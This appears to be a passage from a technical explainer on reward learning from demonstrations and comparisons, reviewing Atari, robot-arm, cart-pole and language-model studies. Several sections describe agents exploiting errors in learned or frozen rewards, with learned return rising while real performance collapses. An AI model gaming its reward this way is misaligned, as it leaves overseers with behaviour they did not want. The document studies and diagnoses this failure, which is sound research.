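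A learned reward can be highly accurate and still lead to such failures. Suppose an agent can choose between one good behaviour worth 2 points and 1,000 bad ones worth 0, and the learned reward adds an independent random error to each, with a standard deviation of 1. The reward ranks the good behaviour above a randomly chosen bad one 92% of the time. But the agent looks for the behaviour with the highest score, which is the good one only about 12% of the time. The rest of the time, training favours a bad behaviour whose score is inflated by a large error.

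Irrelevant inputs create more opportunities for error. When Tien and colleagues removed the joint angles and speeds from the reward's inputs in the reaching task, performance improved greatly, though accuracy on new comparisons rose only slightly. But a designer first has to work out which inputs don't matter. Penalizing large or rapidly changing rewards may also help, as it did for Nayak and colleagues' off-road vehicle in 2026.

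A frozen reward function keeps reinforcing the spinning however long training continues. New queries let the teacher see the spinning and reject it, which is why Tien and colleagues recommend interactive queries.

The teacher may need to make several rounds of corrections. In the calculation above, about 23 bad behaviours score higher than the good one even if the good one's score is exactly right. The teacher would have to reject them one by one, unless each rejection also lowered the scores of similar behaviours.

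AIRL's classifier provides a similar correction without further help from the teacher, but only until the reward is frozen. This may be why new agents trained on Gleave and colleagues' AIRL rewards performed so poorly.

Neither approach can correct an error that never shows up during training. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) cites the video game CoinRun, where the coin is always on the right in the training levels and an agent may learn to run right instead of getting the coin. Only demonstrations or comparisons from levels with the coin elsewhere can distinguish these goals. Tien and colleagues note that an agent can make this mistake even with a perfect reward, so a failure in a new level doesn't prove that the reward is wrong.

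### Finding the fault

Several of these faults look alike from the outside. The tests below help to separate them.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Some runs succeed and others collapse | Unstable training or too little teaching | Add seeds, then repeat with twice as many demonstrations or comparisons |
| The agent repeats a particular flaw in the demonstrations | IRL has read a mistake as a goal | Ask the teacher to compare an attempt that has the flaw with one that doesn't |
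| The learned reward barely separates behaviours that teachers feel strongly about | Teachers disagree, or answer carelessly | Ask each teacher some questions twice, and fit a separate reward to each teacher |
| One or two new answers change the learned reward drastically | The assumed β is too high | Lower β, or estimate it from behaviour under a known reward |
| The learned return rises while behaviour gets worse | The agent exploits an error in the reward | Score a known good attempt with the learned reward, and see whether the bad behaviour scores higher |
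| Both the learned return and the behaviour stay poor | Policy training has failed | Train on the true reward or a simple hand-written one with the same settings |
| The agent fails after the layout changes | The reward or the policy relies on something irrelevant | Train a new policy in the new layout on the frozen reward. If it succeeds, the old policy was at fault |

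## Using demonstrations first and feedback afterwards

Agents that learn from comparisons start slowly because their early behaviour gives the teacher little useful to judge, while agents that learn from demonstrations pick up their teacher's mistakes. Using demonstrations first and comparisons afterwards could ease both problems. The demonstrations get the agent past its random early behaviour, and the teacher's judgements then correct the mistakes it learned from them. Even skilled people's demonstrations may need correcting. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) cites a driving study which suggests that people want an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they do.

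In this order, the demonstration stage could give the comparison stage a policy, a probability distribution over possible rewards, or a trained reward network, and the choice seems to matter a great deal.

### Passing on a policy

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, added demonstrations to Christiano and colleagues' method. An expert game tester had recorded between three and nine episodes of each of nine Atari games. The training then went as follows:

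1. Train a policy to imitate the recordings.
2. Let it play, and ask the teacher to compare 500 pairs of clips from its games.
3. Fit a reward to the answers.
4. Train the policy on the recordings again, this time with the learned reward as well.
5. Let the agent practise on the learned reward, ask for more comparisons, refit the reward, and repeat.

The recordings stay in the agent's memory throughout, and part of its training objective keeps the estimated value of the expert's actions above that of other actions. One version of the method also uses the recordings to train the reward. It pairs every clip from step 2 with a random clip from the demonstrations and labels the demonstration as better. This adds 1,000 comparisons without any work for the teacher.

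A simulated judge answered the questions in most of the experiments. The table gives average scores after 50 million steps of practice and 6,800 comparisons. The agents in the last column also used the automatic comparisons.

| Game | Demonstrator | Comparisons only | Demonstrations and comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 16,204 | 3,000 | 4,100 |
| Breakout | 38 | 100 | 85 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 |
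| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | No progress | 3,000 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 19 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | No progress | 52,000 |
| Q*bert | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 1,000 | 500 |

Demonstrations helped most in games where an agent rarely scores by chance. With comparisons alone, the agent made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, for the same reason that comparisons failed in *DERAIL*'s Branching task. In the ninth game, Hero, extra comparisons did not help without demonstrations. In Q*bert, an agent with demonstrations and about 1,100 comparisons outscored one with 6,800 comparisons and no demonstrations. A fifth of the recordings, typically a single episode, improved performance significantly, and half of them worked about as well as the full set.

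The combined agents still played far worse than the demonstrator in most games, but the learned reward was only part of the cause. Agents trained with the same demonstrations and the true reward scored only 4,640 in Montezuma's Revenge and 21,800 in Q*bert.

The comparisons also helped. Combining only about 1,000 of them with demonstrations beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games. The clearest exception was Private Eye, where comparisons made an imitating agent much worse unless the automatic ones were included.

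Continuing to train on demonstrations can lower an agent's score, as happened in the racing game Enduro. The demonstrator averaged 641 points. An agent that learned from comparisons alone reached 1,600, but one that also used demonstrations reached only 1,200 because its training kept favouring the weaker demonstrator's actions. Ibarz and colleagues tried fading out this preference during training, which raised scores in Enduro but lowered them in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the agent still needed the guidance. A similar problem arose in Breakout, where the demonstrator never tunnelled behind the wall of bricks and the automatic comparisons lowered the agent's score.

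Ibarz and colleagues estimate that demonstrations typically halve the human time needed to reach a given level of play. They assume 750 comparisons per hour, so the full 6,800 take about nine hours and half take about four and a half. The demonstrations last from 12 minutes for Private Eye and Breakout to 84 minutes for Q*bert. If they replace half the comparisons, they save time in every game, although this doesn't count the hours the expert spent learning to play.

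When contractors replaced the simulated judge, scores were similar in most games but clearly lower in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong, even though the agents had also learned from expert demonstrations. The contractors made mistakes in 5–10% of their answers, and they also judged play by criteria other than the score. In Montezuma's Revenge they penalized deaths, which don't affect the score, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring.

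Demonstrations did not remove the need for a teacher during training. Ibarz and colleagues froze the rewards learned in successful runs and trained new agents on them. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse than the originals. They exploited flaws in the frozen reward, so their return under it climbed while the game score collapsed. In the original runs, the teacher could mark down such behaviour as soon as it appeared.

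### Passing on a belief about the reward

Recording several hours of play is realistic for a video game but not for most robots. Bıyık and colleagues' method, DemPref, needs much less data because it assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. It starts with a belief, which is a probability distribution over the weights w, and updates it with the demonstrations:

belief(w) ∝ prior(w) × exp(β · w · f)

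Here f is the total of each feature over all demonstrations, and β is the demonstrator's assumed reliability. The learner then asks for comparisons, and after each answer it multiplies its belief in each w by the probability of that answer under w.

In most of their experiments, the researchers set β to 0.02 for demonstrations, while their model of comparisons is equivalent to β = 1. One extra unit of return therefore makes a demonstrated path only e^0.02 ≈ 1.02 times as likely, but multiplies the odds of preferring a clip by 2.72. A demonstration shifts the belief slightly in the right direction, and a few clear answers to comparisons can outweigh it.

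With simulated teachers, one demonstration followed by ten comparisons gave as accurate a reward as 30 comparisons alone in a driving simulator, 35 in Lunar Lander and 20 in a task where a robot arm reaches for a goal. One demonstration therefore replaced between 10 and 25 comparisons. At five seconds per comparison, that saves the teacher 50 to 125 seconds, so a demonstration that takes several minutes to record would take longer than the comparisons it replaces.

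More demonstrations weren't always better. Three demonstrations worked better than one in Lunar Lander and, at first, in the driving simulator. In the arm task, three worked worse than one, but still better than none. Good demonstrations are harder to produce for the arm, and several poor ones made the learner more confident in the wrong weights.

Bıyık and colleagues also prove that demonstrations should come first. A demonstration that the teacher gives unprompted carries the same information whenever it arrives, but the learner can choose better questions once it has seen the demonstration. If someone has already shown that the arm should stay low, the learner can instead ask how close the arm may pass to an obstacle.

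In simulation, a learner that saw a demonstration before its 15 questions did consistently but only slightly better than one that saw the same demonstration afterwards. Both did much better than a learner without a demonstration, especially when they had asked few questions. The proof doesn't cover learners that request particular demonstrations, such as the one Bajgar and colleagues built, because earlier comparisons could improve those requests too. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that the best order may then depend on how much effort each source takes and how much information it provides.

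The learner can also use a rule to decide when to stop asking questions. Each question has a cost, which someone has to set by deciding how many bits of information a minute of the teacher's time is worth. The learner picks the question with the highest information gain minus cost, and stops when even that question's gain is less than its cost.

Fifteen people then taught a real robot arm in two ways, steering it with a keyboard. In one condition they gave five demonstrations to an IRL method, and in the other they gave one demonstration and answered 15 comparisons. These two amounts of teaching had led to similar accuracy in simulation. The arm then had to work in layouts different from the one used for teaching.

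Participants judged that the robot taught with comparisons did the task better, and they would rather use that system again; both results were statistically significant. Many people had struggled to steer the arm, and several of the IRL robots never reached for the goal. Their rewards put so much weight on avoiding an obstacle that, when the obstacle was closer to the robot than during teaching, the penalty for going near it outweighed the reward for reaching the goal.

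People didn't find the combined system significantly easier to use (p = 0.297). The program took about 45 seconds to compute each question, so people waited 11 minutes in total. The study is good evidence that comparisons can make up for a poor set of demonstrations. But it had no group that gave only comparisons, so the evidence that a demonstration reduces the number of comparisons needed comes from the simulations.

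### Passing on a reward network: two small student studies

The most direct way to combine the approaches is to train AIRL on demonstrations, then pass its reward network and policy to a method that learns from comparisons. Two bachelor's theses at Delft University of Technology tried this in 2024. Both are small studies with simulated teachers. They deserve attention mainly because this simple combination of two standard methods gave surprising results.

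Bătrîneanu (2024), in *Exploring the Synergy between Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether demonstrations reduce the number of comparisons an agent needs. The table shows results on cart-pole, averaged over five seeds. To produce the flawed demonstrations, the program sometimes replaced an expert's actions with random ones.

| Demonstrations | Comparisons | Score |
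|---|---|---|
| None | 250 | 171 |
| None | 1,400 | 208 |
| 20 optimal | 10 | 425 |
| 60 optimal | 10 | 396 |
| 150 flawed | 250 | 11 |
| 1,400 flawed | 1,400 | 108 |

The thesis concludes that optimal demonstrations reduced the number of comparisons by about 93%, although a drop from 1,400 to 10 is 99%. Neither figure measures a benefit of combining the methods, because AIRL alone had already come close to the maximum score of 500 during training. The ten comparisons didn't visibly help and may have done some harm. In effect, the thesis tests good demonstrations against comparisons, and the demonstrations work much better.

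The agent trained only on comparisons was also a weak baseline. It scored 208, less than half the maximum, because the experiments used the fixed-length version of CartPole from the seals package, which runs for 500 steps. The thesis names a different version, CartPole-v0, whose episodes last at most 200 steps, and counts an average of 195 as solving it. Given how many comparisons the agent received on such a simple task, its low score may be due to the settings or the length of training as much as the kind of teaching.

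No combination of flawed demonstrations and comparisons scored above 109. One agent started from the reward and policy that AIRL learned from 1,400 flawed demonstrations, then trained on 1,400 comparisons. It did about half as well as an agent trained on the same number of comparisons with no demonstrations.

Bătrîneanu found no saving on a second task, swinging up a pendulum, where scores closer to zero are better. In the results table, 1,400 comparisons alone scored −318, the best combination with flawed demonstrations scored −332, and the best with optimal demonstrations scored −558. The standard deviations all exceed 300, so this order may be due to chance. The text gives a different score, −132, for comparisons alone.

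In *Decreasing the number of demonstrations required for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ogurlu (2024) asked the opposite question, whether comparisons can make up for a shortage of good demonstrations. On the same 500-step cart-pole, AIRL needed only two optimal demonstrations to learn a reward that trained near-perfect agents. When Ogurlu switched to a less reliable demonstrator, which averaged 474 steps with a standard deviation of 64, AIRL learned a clearly worse reward.

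Adding comparisons did not improve the reward that AIRL learned from these demonstrations, even though the demonstrator achieved 95% of the maximum score. Ogurlu used either 20 demonstrations followed by 100 comparisons or 60 followed by 300, then froze each reward and trained new policies on it. These policies scored only about 160 on average, which was worse than with AIRL's reward before any comparisons.

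The figure of 160 is close to the 171 that Bătrîneanu's agent reached with 250 comparisons and no demonstrations. The two studies used different settings, so the similarity may be a coincidence. But we would expect similar figures if the comparison stage had erased most of what AIRL had learned.

### Why a handed-over reward can get worse

Ogurlu suggests that AIRL learned a false reward, which then misled the comparison learner, but didn't test this. A simpler explanation is that AIRL's reward gave the comparison learner a starting value, which is not the same as giving it evidence.

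In the park example, where eight of ten demonstrations take the road, IRL gives the road a weight of w ≈ 1.39. A comparison learner then starts from this weight, and the teacher prefers the road in three of five comparisons. If the learner fits these five answers fully, it ends at w = ln(3/2) ≈ 0.41, the same weight it would have reached without any demonstrations. If it stops early, the weight ends between 0.41 and 1.39, depending on the learning rate. Fitting the ten demonstrations and five comparisons together gives w = ln(11/4) ≈ 1.01.

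A network has thousands of weights, so training on comparisons rarely overwrites everything it learned from the demonstrations. The comparisons change the reward for states that appear in the clips, and also affect the reward for states that don't. The loss has no term for preserving what the network learned from the demonstrations. Brown and colleagues, who propose an alternative in their 2025 paper on mixed feedback, note that the network can lose information found only in the demonstrations this way.

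The scale of the reward may add to the damage. AIRL fits its reward to single steps, whereas the comparison learner adds up rewards over whole clips. Suppose AIRL's reward is 0.5 higher per step for steady balancing than for wobbling. Over 50 steps the difference is 25, so the Bradley–Terry model gives a probability of almost 1 that the teacher will choose the steady clip. Pairs that the model predicts correctly then barely change the network, while each wrong prediction produces close to the largest possible gradient with respect to the reward difference, so a few awkward or mistaken answers can cause most of the changes. Rescaling the reward before the handover should help.

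A good starting policy can also make the comparisons less useful. Once AIRL has taught the agent to balance, most clips show an upright pole. Two such clips have the same true reward, so a simulated judge that has to pick one chooses at random, and the network learns from these random choices. The new policies in Ogurlu's test then started from scratch and at first dropped the pole, which the clips may rarely have shown.

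The two earlier methods are less exposed to these problems than the methods in the theses, which used the demonstrations only once. Ibarz and colleagues kept the demonstrations in training to the end, and DemPref multiplies the evidence from demonstrations and feedback into one belief.

### Fitting one reward to both

If forgetting is the trouble, the obvious remedy is to fit the reward to demonstrations and comparisons at the same time. *Adversarial Imitation Learning with Preferences* does this by adding comparisons to the training of an adversarial classifier. LEOPARD, Brown and colleagues' method from August 2025, instead turns everything the teacher provides into rankings. A comparison ranks one clip above another. A demonstration ranks above everything the agent has done, and a recording of a failed attempt ranks below it. For each item in a ranking, the model gives the probability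 that the teacher would choose it over everything ranked lower:

P(item) = exp(R(item)) / (exp(R(item)) + Σ exp(R(lower item)))

With only one lower item, this is the Bradley–Terry model. If a demonstration has a learned return of 3 and the agent's four attempts each have a return of 0, the probability for the demonstration is 83%. If the agent finds a way to raise the return of all four attempts to 2, the probability falls to 40%, and the reward must then be refit using something that still separates the expert from the agent. The comparisons remain in the same loss, so the reward must also stay consistent with them. If the ranking part of the loss falls below log 2 ≈ 0.69, every one of these probabilities is above one half, so the reward agrees with every ranking the teacher gave.

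Brown and colleagues tested LEOPARD on four simulated tasks with 16 seeds each and compared it with two other methods. One was the adversarial method, and the other followed the usual sequence, with a neural-network form of maximum-entropy IRL first and comparisons afterwards. LEOPARD outperformed both by a wide margin on every task.

The conditions favoured LEOPARD somewhat. It received rankings of the demonstrations, which the rivals couldn't use, and the researchers set the amount of teaching by how much LEOPARD needed to do moderately well. They did give the rivals a fair chance on training length, trying several for each and reporting the best. But they left out the adversarial method's initial exploration and its way of choosing questions, reasoning that LEOPARD could use these too.

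A second experiment kept the amount of feedback roughly constant and varied the mix, for example by using half as many demonstrations and half as many comparisons. No mix was best in every environment. Demonstrations alone did best in Lunar Lander and on the four-legged Ant, demonstrations with comparisons did best on the running HalfCheetah, and a mix that included failed attempts did best in a small grid with a cliff. Demonstrations with comparisons did consistently well, so they are a reasonable choice when nobody knows in advance which kind of feedback suits the task.

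LEOPARD also assumes that a demonstration is better than anything the agent will ever do. This would have been false in Enduro, where the agents soon outplayed the demonstrator. Brown and colleagues took their demonstrations from agents trained on the true reward, so their tests don't show how much a mediocre demonstrator would limit the agent.

MAVRL, the Bayesian method from Baur and colleagues, learns a shared reward differently. One network estimates the reward of each action and how uncertain that estimate is. Each kind of feedback has its own formula for the probability of the teacher's response under a given reward, and the program adds the logarithms of these probabilities. The designer doesn't have to decide how many comparisons a demonstration is worth, but does have to specify how noisy each kind of feedback is, which affects their relative weight in much the same way.

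Baur and colleagues tested the method with comparisons and demonstrations, then added ratings and *stops*, in which the teacher halts an agent that is doing too badly. A score of 100 again means that the agent did as well as one trained on the true reward.

| Task | Better of the two alone | Comparisons and demonstrations | With ratings and stops added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 80.4 (demonstrations) | 80.1 | 100.0 |
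| Grid with a sparse reward | 95.0 (demonstrations) | 90.0 | 100.0 |
| Grid with traps | 78.3 (comparisons) | 77.1 | 95.3 |
| Acrobot | 99.7 (demonstrations) | 99.0 | 97.9 |
| Cart-pole | 97.4 (demonstrations) | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Lunar Lander | 115.7 (demonstrations) | 75.6 | 93.5 |

Combining comparisons and demonstrations beat the better source alone only in cart-pole, even though the combined learner had all the data that each single-source learner had. In most tasks, the combination roughly matched the better source. That is still useful because a designer may not know beforehand which source will work. In the grid with traps, for example, demonstrations alone scored only 46.5. But in Lunar Lander, adding 256 comparisons to 32 demonstrations lowered the score by 40 points. More data shouldn't make a learner do worse if its model of the teacher is right and its training works well, so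 at least one of these conditions probably failed.

In the grids, the larger gains came from adding ratings and stops, perhaps partly because this increased the total amount of feedback. When Baur and colleagues held the total number of items constant, mixtures matched or beat the best single kind of feedback in the three control tasks. In the grids, using only one informative kind was often better than using a mixture.

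Fitting one reward to all the sources together clearly worked better than training separate rewards and averaging them. The joint fit scored 93.5 in Lunar Lander and 95.3 in the grid with traps, while averaging scored 59.9 and 47.3. Separate rewards differ in scale and shaping, so their average can mean very little.

Flawed demonstrations still do the most damage when a learner fits demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and stops together. Baur and colleagues made one source at a time deviate from the learner's model, for example by making it noisier. In the cliff and sparse-reward grids, the learner kept at least 90% of its score when comparisons, ratings or stops were unreliable, but only 38% and 50%, respectively, when demonstrations were. It did about as badly when all four sources were unreliable.

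The learner had one demonstration in these grids, alongside 64 comparisons, 64 ratings and 256 stops. That single demonstration could do so much damage partly because the model treats each step as a separate choice by the expert. A 20-step recording counts as 20 pieces of evidence, so overestimating the demonstrator's skill makes the learner far too confident. DemPref guards against this by using a very low β for demonstrations.

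*Residual Reward Models* (2025) offers a simpler design, which keeps the two stages but protects the result of the first. It splits the reward into two parts:

reward = prior reward + learned residual

The prior reward stays fixed, and the program fits only the residual to the comparisons, again with the Bradley–Terry model. The residual network also receives the prior reward as an input, so it can learn, for example, that the prior is too high in certain states. A reward from IRL could serve as the prior.

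Freezing the prior preserves the influence of the demonstrations only if something also discourages large residuals. Otherwise, in the park, where the prior is 1.39 and the comparisons alone give 0.41, the residual would be −0.98 and the total would be 0.41 as before. If we add a penalty of half the square of the residual to the loss, the residual shrinks to −0.52 and the total weight becomes 0.87. The strength of the penalty reflects how much we trust the demonstrations, as β does in DemPref and MAVRL.

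### Language models

Developers usually train language models in the same order. *Joint Reward and Policy Learning with Demonstrations and Human Feedback Improves Alignment* describes the standard recipe, in which a developer first fine-tunes the model on demonstrations, such as good replies written by people, then fits a reward to human feedback, and finally trains the model on that reward with reinforcement learning.

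The first stage is behavioural cloning, which serves the same purpose as it did in Atari. A model that has only learned to predict text may continue a question with more questions instead of answering it. Asking people which of two such continuations is better would reveal little about what makes a good answer. After fine-tuning on demonstrations, both replies are usually real attempts to answer, so people can compare their accuracy or tone.

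This recipe passes on a policy rather than a reward network, so it avoids the handover that went wrong in the Delft theses. But the reward is never trained on the demonstrations. If the people writing the replies are consistently careful about something that the comparisons don't test, the reward isn't trained to favor that care, and reinforcement learning may remove it from the policy. *Joint Reward and Policy Learning with Demonstrations and Human Feedback Improves Alignment* observes that the two kinds of data reflect people's preferences in different ways, and proposes learning the reward and the policy jointly from both.

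IRL can also supply the reward for a language model without any comparisons. The 2025 paper on learning reasoning rewards from expert demonstrations does this with an adversarial method. Baur and colleagues note that MAVRL builds on a Bayesian IRL method that other researchers have applied to language reward models.

The methods that combine both sources in small control tasks are still unproven for language models. Brown and colleagues say LEOPARD could fine-tune language models but didn't try it, and MAVRL was tested only in simulated environments with simulated teachers. The mixed results in Lunar Lander are a reason to compare a joint reward with the standard recipe, using the same demonstrations and comparisons, and to include models trained on each source alone.
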